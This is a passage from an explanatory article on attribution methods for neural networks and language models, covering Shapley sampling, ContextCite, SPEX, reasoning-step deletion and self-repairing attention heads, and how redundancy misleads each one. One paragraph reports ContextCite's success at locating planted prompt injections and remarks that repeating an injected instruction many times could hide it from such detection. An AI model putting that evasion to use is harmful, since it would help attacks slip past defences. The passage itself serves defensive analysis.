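Redundancy increases the number of samples needed. If any one of $n$ features is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, only the first of them in each order gets any credit, and the standard error relative to the score is $\sqrt{(n-1)/m}$. To bring it down to 10 percent on an image of 196 patches takes:

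| Interchangeable patches | Shapley value of each | Standard deviation | Orders | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 19,502 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 400 | 78,002 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 900 | 175,502 |

A pilot run can also mislead when credits are rare. With 50 interchangeable patches and 20 orders, each patch has a 67 percent chance of never coming first. Its credit is then 0 in every order, so its measured standard deviation is 0 and, by the formula, it needs no more samples. Using the largest standard deviation across patches avoids this, because every order has a patch that comes first.

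When sampling would require too many random orders, one can instead approximate the averages inside the network. The 2019 method of Ancona and colleagues calculates each feature's expected effect over all groups of other features of a given size, for every possible size. It treats the group as random and passes a mean and a variance through each layer instead of a single value. For $N$ features this takes on the order of $N^2$ evaluations, or about 38,000 for 196 patches. The results have no sampling noise, but they contain an approximation error that more computation does not remove. The user also has to rebuild every layer to handle distributions.

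## Applying the method to language models

A language model returns text, so the user has to convert the output to a number before scoring anything. The usual number is the log-probability of the model's original answer. The user can then remove passages from the prompt, steps from the model's written reasoning, or components inside the model.

### Scoring the parts of a prompt

A language model generates an answer one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on all the text before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum. For a context $C$, a question $q$ and an answer $a$ of $T$ tokens:

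$$\log p(a \mid C, q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid C, q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

The single-removal score of passage $i$ is how far this number falls when the passage is missing:

$$R_i = \log p(a \mid C, q) - \log p(a \mid C_{\setminus i}, q)$$

1. Generate an answer from the full prompt and store it with its log-probability.
2. Divide the context into passages, sentences or words.
3. Delete one of them, put the stored answer after the shortened prompt, and run the model once over the combined text.
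4. Add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and subtract the sum from the stored value.

The model writes nothing new in step 3, because a new answer could differ through random sampling alone, and there is no obvious way to subtract one answer from another. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that removing the passage halves the answer's probability. Longer answers tend to produce larger scores because the sum has more terms.

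These scores identify the text that caused an answer, which may not be text that supports it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls finding the cause contributive attribution and finding support corroborative attribution. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, contributive attribution points to the misread sentence, while corroborative attribution may find no supporting text.

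A passage that supports the answer can also score near zero because the model learned the same fact in training, and deleting the passage does not remove that knowledge. Earlier sentences in the stored answer can also be a redundant source. Suppose the answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If one scores only the second sentence, deleting the birth year from the context has little effect, because the first sentence still contains it.

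Deletion can also change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie.

### Two passages that state the same fact

The following example and its probabilities are invented. A user asks when a bridge opened, two retrieved passages both give the year as 1931, and the model answers "1931".

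| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "1931" | Log-probability | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.98 | −0.02 | 3.89 |
| Only the first | 0.97 | −0.03 | 3.48 |
| Only the second | 0.96 | −0.04 | 3.18 |
| Neither | 0.02 | −3.91 | −3.89 |

Removing the first passage lowers the log-probability by 0.02, removing the second lowers it by 0.01, and removing both lowers it by 3.89. The two individual scores add up to less than 1 percent of the combined drop. A user who deleted every passage scoring below 0.1 would delete both and lose the answer.

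Measuring the scores in logits reduces the shortfall only slightly. The scores become 0.71 and 0.42, which together account for about 15 percent of the total gap of 7.78. The rest of the shortfall comes from the redundancy itself. Conditioning on the rest of the prompt doesn't solve this either, since the redundancy score of Sengupta and colleagues is also zero for each of two exact duplicates.

Removing both passages together would reveal their joint effect, but such groups are hard to find in long prompts, especially when the passages paraphrase each other.

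### ContextCite

ContextCite deletes a random half of the context at a time, so some of its prompts lack both copies of a repeated fact. It fits a linear surrogate to the results:

1. Divide the context into sentences.
2. Draw a random mask that keeps each sentence with probability 1/2.
3. Delete the other sentences and compute the probability $p$ of the stored answer.
4. Convert it to a logit, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$.
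5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 32 times.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the mask, using the lasso to set small weights to zero.
7. Report the weights as scores.

On the constructed example, a fit to all four combinations without the lasso's penalty gives the passages weights of 4.04 and 3.74. Both passages get substantial credit, and the weights sum to the total gap.

In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 masks were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression would need at least as many masks as sentences. The lasso can work with fewer if only a few sentences matter, because the number of masks needed then grows in proportion to $k \log d$, where $k$ is the number of sentences that matter and $d$ is the total number of sentences.

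To check that $k$ is usually small, the researchers counted the sentences whose removal alone changed the answer's probability by a factor of at least 2. They found few such sentences even in long contexts. But this count leaves out redundant sentences, so contexts may contain more relevant sentences than were counted.

The researchers themselves suspect that the linear model fails when many sentences contain the same information. How soon this happens depends on the number of masks. If any one of several copies is enough for the answer, only a mask that drops them all reveals that they matter:

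| Copies of the fact | Chance that a mask drops them all | Chance that none of 32 masks does | Chance that none of 256 masks does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1.4% | Below 0.01% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 36% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 97% | 78% |

With two or three copies, 32 masks will almost always show an effect. With ten, the method will probably give all the copies a weight near zero, just as single removal does.

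Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few masks and checking whether the surrogate predicts their outputs, but this check has the same weakness. With five copies of a fact, there is a 78 percent chance that eight held-back masks all keep at least one, so the surrogate could pass the check while missing the fact. Comparing the sum of the weights with the total gap would reveal the shortfall and takes only one more forward pass, with no context.

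### How well ContextCite performs

The main evaluation used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: HotpotQA, which has multi-page questions; TyDi QA, which has questions about a single Wikipedia article; and CNN DailyMail, which has news stories for the models to summarise.

One measure was how far the log-probability fell after deleting the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. The other, which resembles the Sensitivity-n test, was the rank correlation between the falls predicted by the scores and the actual falls after random deletions. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat single removal, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

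Single removal is by construction the best possible method when only one sentence is deleted, so the comparisons with three and five deletions are more informative. ContextCite also needs fewer passes on long contexts. TyDi QA articles average 166 sentences, so single removal takes about five times as many passes as ContextCite with 32 masks.

Individual words were harder to score than sentences. On DROP, a set of questions about short passages, the word scores predicted the effects of random deletions less well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer may depend on many words, or that words interact more strongly than sentences do.

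They also tested whether the highest-scoring sentence would reveal a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in the context. It did so in 90 percent of 20 handwritten attacks and about 85 percent of 22 computer-optimised attacks on Phi-3-mini, and in about 99 percent of 91 optimised attacks on Llama-3-8B. The paper's summary figure of more than 95 percent matches only the Llama-3-8B result.

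In one apparent miss, Phi-3-mini had refused to summarise an article about the town of Tupper Lake, and ContextCite ranked a sentence about a protester's self-immolation above the planted text. The ranking was correct, since the model refused even without the planted text.

Each attack was planted in a single place. An attacker could lower the score of each copy by repeating the instruction. Two copies should still stand out, but ten might not.

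In one HotpotQA example, the weights are ambiguous in a different way. The question is which artist worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, and Llama-3-8B correctly answers Steven Wilson. Four sentences about him and his album get similar weights, from 1.46 to 1.82. The question requires combining facts, but four interchangeable sentences could have produced the same weights. Telling these cases apart requires scoring combinations of sentences.

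### Searching for interactions among many inputs

Existing methods for scoring interactions stop at about 20 features. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, extend the search to about 1,000 by assuming that only a few combinations matter. They write the output as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of features:

$$f(m) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{\langle m, k \rangle} F(k)$$

Here $m$ is the mask, $k$ marks the members of a group, and $\langle m, k \rangle$ is the number of members present. Each term therefore changes sign whenever one member of its group appears or disappears. The coefficient $F(k)$ gives the term's size.

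For two features, the coefficients separate redundancy from joint necessity:

| Group | Either feature suffices | Both features are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| First alone | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Second alone | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Both | −1/4 | 1/4 |

The single-feature coefficients are the same in both cases, so a linear surrogate cannot distinguish them. The coefficient of the pair has opposite signs in the two cases.

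SPEX finds the large coefficients in three steps:

1. It chooses masks so that the coefficients fall into a few hundred bins, each of which reveals only the sum of its contents. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one of them.
2. It repeats the measurements with a chosen set of features switched from present to absent and vice versa. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched features. The pattern of sign changes therefore identifies the group.
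3. It estimates the coefficients it has identified, removes their contribution from the other bins, and searches those bins again.

Step 2 uses an error-correcting code, the kind that recovers a message from a noisy radio signal, to choose which features to switch, because the many small coefficients act as noise. With Kang and colleagues' settings, the code reliably identifies groups of up to five features. This takes about $3 \times 2^8 \times 5 \times \log_2 n$ forward passes for $n$ features, or roughly 38,000 for 1,000 features, all of which can run in parallel.

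The researchers tested SPEX on film reviews with a small classifier, and on the question-answering datasets HotpotQA and DROP with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured how well each method's surrogate predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks per input. On this measure, SPEX did up to 20 percent better than methods that score features individually. In "Her acting never fails to impress", single-feature scores are positive for both "never" and "fails", while SPEX finds that the two words matter as a pair.

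SPEX works better on small redundant groups than on large ones. If any one of $n$ copies is enough, every group of copies has a coefficient of the same size, $2^{-n}$. Five copies produce 31 coefficients of 1/32, and ten produce 1,023 coefficients of about 0.001. No small subset of these dominates, so the assumption behind the search fails. The accuracy test would hardly detect the failure, because a random mask drops all ten copies only once in 1,024 draws.

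Kang and colleagues also report that, on HotpotQA, the interactions align with the sentences that human annotators marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that this agreement does not validate the combinations SPEX returns, because the annotations list sentences without grouping them. The annotators also marked what a reader needs to answer correctly, which may differ from what the model used.

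*ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces the number of forward passes about tenfold. It runs the language model on random masks, fits boosted decision trees to the outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because when an interaction is large, some of its members usually have large effects individually. Two redundant passages fit that pattern, since their individual coefficients are as large as the pair's. The method still takes thousands of passes, so it makes sense to run ContextCite first and search for interactions only when its surrogate poorly predicts the model's outputs on held-out masks.

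### Removing steps from written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. One can treat each reasoning step as a feature, delete it and see whether the final answer changes. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* for four models on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems).

The researchers drew 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, and generated three reasoning traces per problem with each model. Of the 2,520 traces, 1,880 led to the correct answer, and they measured redundancy only on those. They divided the text into steps at paragraph breaks and at words such as "therefore" and "wait". For a sample of traces, they deleted each step in turn, ended the model's thinking at that point and asked for the answer. They called a step critical if deleting it made the answer wrong.

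| Model | Critical steps, GSM8K | Critical steps, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 8.9% | 0.2% |

In every setting, more than 91 percent of steps were therefore individually dispensable, but they could not necessarily all be deleted together. Suppose a trace contains a five-step solution followed by a check that repeats all five steps. Deleting any one of the ten steps leaves a complete copy, so none is critical, but the model may still need five of them.

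Reasoning models often state a result and then restate it while checking. When Zhai and colleagues kept only the last 5 percent of QwQ-32B's traces on MATH-500, a judge could still recover the answer every time. If the last few steps all contain the answer, deleting any single step leaves the answer in the trace.

Deleting a step from the finished text also leaves its influence on later steps. If step 3 calculates that a train travels 60 miles and step 4 uses that figure, deleting step 3 leaves the 60 in step 4. To find out whether the model needed step 3 to reach the answer, one would have to delete it and have the model rewrite everything after it. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether the finished text still needs a step, not whether writing the step helped the model.

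They also removed groups of steps by cutting traces off early. On average, they could remove the last 61 to 93 percent of the steps and the models still answered correctly. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step was enough for a correct answer in at least half of the traces.

This is stronger evidence that the steps are jointly dispensable. However, the shortest trace defined in the study contains one step, so the figures do not measure how often the model would answer correctly with no reasoning. If the model can solve an easy problem directly, that ability alone makes every step look redundant. When a separate model, GPT-4o mini, had to find the answer in the shortened text, the removable share fell to between 31 and 60 percent.

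Zhai and colleagues tried a simple way to exploit the redundancy, stopping DeepSeek-R1's MATH-500 traces as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number. This cut the text by 68 percent but lowered accuracy from 72.5 to 32.5 percent, because the model often repeats intermediate results.

### Minimal cores of a reasoning trace

Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, ask how many steps can be removed together. They define a minimal core as the smallest set of steps that preserves the model's original answer, correct or not. They approximate it greedily, much as Carter and colleagues search for sufficient input subsets. Of the steps whose removal preserves the answer, they repeatedly delete the one that does the least harm, measured for example by the fall in the answer's log-probability. They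 stop when no single deletion preserves the answer. The result may be larger than the true minimum, since some steps may be removable only in pairs.

Across four models and six benchmarks, traces shrank from an average of 9.9 steps to 5.3. The shortened traces preserved the original answer in 86 percent of cases. This is puzzling because the procedure accepts only deletions that preserve the answer, so the figure should be 100 percent. The average reduction of 46 percent is therefore only an approximate measure of how many steps can be removed.

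R1-Distill-Qwen-7B appears in both studies, which allows a rough comparison:

| Benchmark | Steps critical on their own (Zhai and colleagues) | Steps left in the core (Chowdhury and Manocha) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4.4% | 49% |
| MATH-500 | 0.5% | 59% |

The columns are not directly comparable because the studies prompted the model and divided its text differently. On MATH-500, its traces averaged 32 steps in one study and 12 in the other. Still, a large gap between the columns is expected if many steps are individually replaceable but collectively necessary.

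A comparison within the second study is better controlled. Chowdhury and Manocha removed half the steps in three ways and measured how often the answer survived, averaging over four of the benchmarks:

| Order of removal | Answers preserved |
|---|---|
| Random | 47% |
| Lowest single-removal score first, computed once | 70% |
| Greedy, recomputed after every deletion | 79% |

Single-removal scores are informative, since they beat random deletion by 23 points. Recomputing them adds another 9 points. Redundancy is a likely reason, because scores computed only once can mark both of two interchangeable steps for deletion.

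Chowdhury and Manocha also report that the three highest-scoring steps account for 65 percent of the total single-removal score, and conclude that a few steps provide most of the support. They note that duplicate steps can each score low even if together they support the answer. The 65 percent therefore describes only the support that no other step can replace. If eight steps duplicate one another and a ninth is unique, the ninth could account for the entire score.

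### Attention heads that compensate for one another

Researchers can also remove parts of the model itself, such as attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 heads. Each head adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input, and the last layer turns this total into logits. To remove a head, researchers usually replace its output with the head's average output over many prompts.

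*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It measured the logit of the correct answer, "Mary", minus the logit of "John". Three "name mover" heads contributed most directly to this difference by copying the correct name. Removing all three lowered the difference by only about 5 percent, because other heads began to copy the name instead. The paper identified eight of these backup heads, which contribute much less when the name movers are working.

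GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, so it could have learned to keep backup components. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which makes dropout an insufficient explanation. When they removed a whole attention layer while the model recalled facts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late layers that normally lower the logit of the most likely token also lowered it less.

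Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the work to single heads, several families of models and ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They measured self-repair as the difference between a head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit, and the actual fall in the logit after the head is removed. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes restoring more than the head had contributed.

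Some of this repair happens without a backup head. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head often shrinks the total, and dividing by a smaller number makes the remaining contributions larger. Suppose a head contributes 2 to a logit of 10, and its removal shrinks the divisor by 5 percent. The remaining 8 becomes 8/0.95 = 8.42, so the logit falls by 1.58 instead of 2. Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling could restore up to about 30 percent of a head's direct effect. They traced another part of the repair to small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and do so less when the head is missing.

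Compensation differs from the redundancy in the two-feature network, where both features supply evidence from the start. Suppose heads A and B write the values $a$ and $b$, and the output is $\min(2, a + b)$. If the heads are redundant, both always write 2. If B compensates for A, then A writes 2 and B writes 0, but B switches to 2 when A is removed.

| Change to the model | Output with redundancy already present | Output with compensation |
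|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Remove A | 2 | 2 |
| Remove B | 2 | 2 |
| Remove A and hold B at its original value | 2 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, A and B each score zero when removed alone, and removing both lowers the output by 2. Only holding B at its original value distinguishes the two cases. This requires access to the model's internals, so a user who can change only the prompt cannot tell whether a second passage was already contributing or began to contribute when the first was removed.

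Holding the later components fixed shows what A was doing in the original run. To find out whether removing A would disable a behaviour, one should instead let them respond, and then remove the backups as well. *ProxySPEX* can search for such groups of components and their backups, because its masks can switch attention heads on and off instead of words. On a question-answering dataset, it found interactions between heads within and across layers. Heads that interact strongly can then be tested together, by removing one and holding another fixed to see whether the second was already active or responded to the removal.
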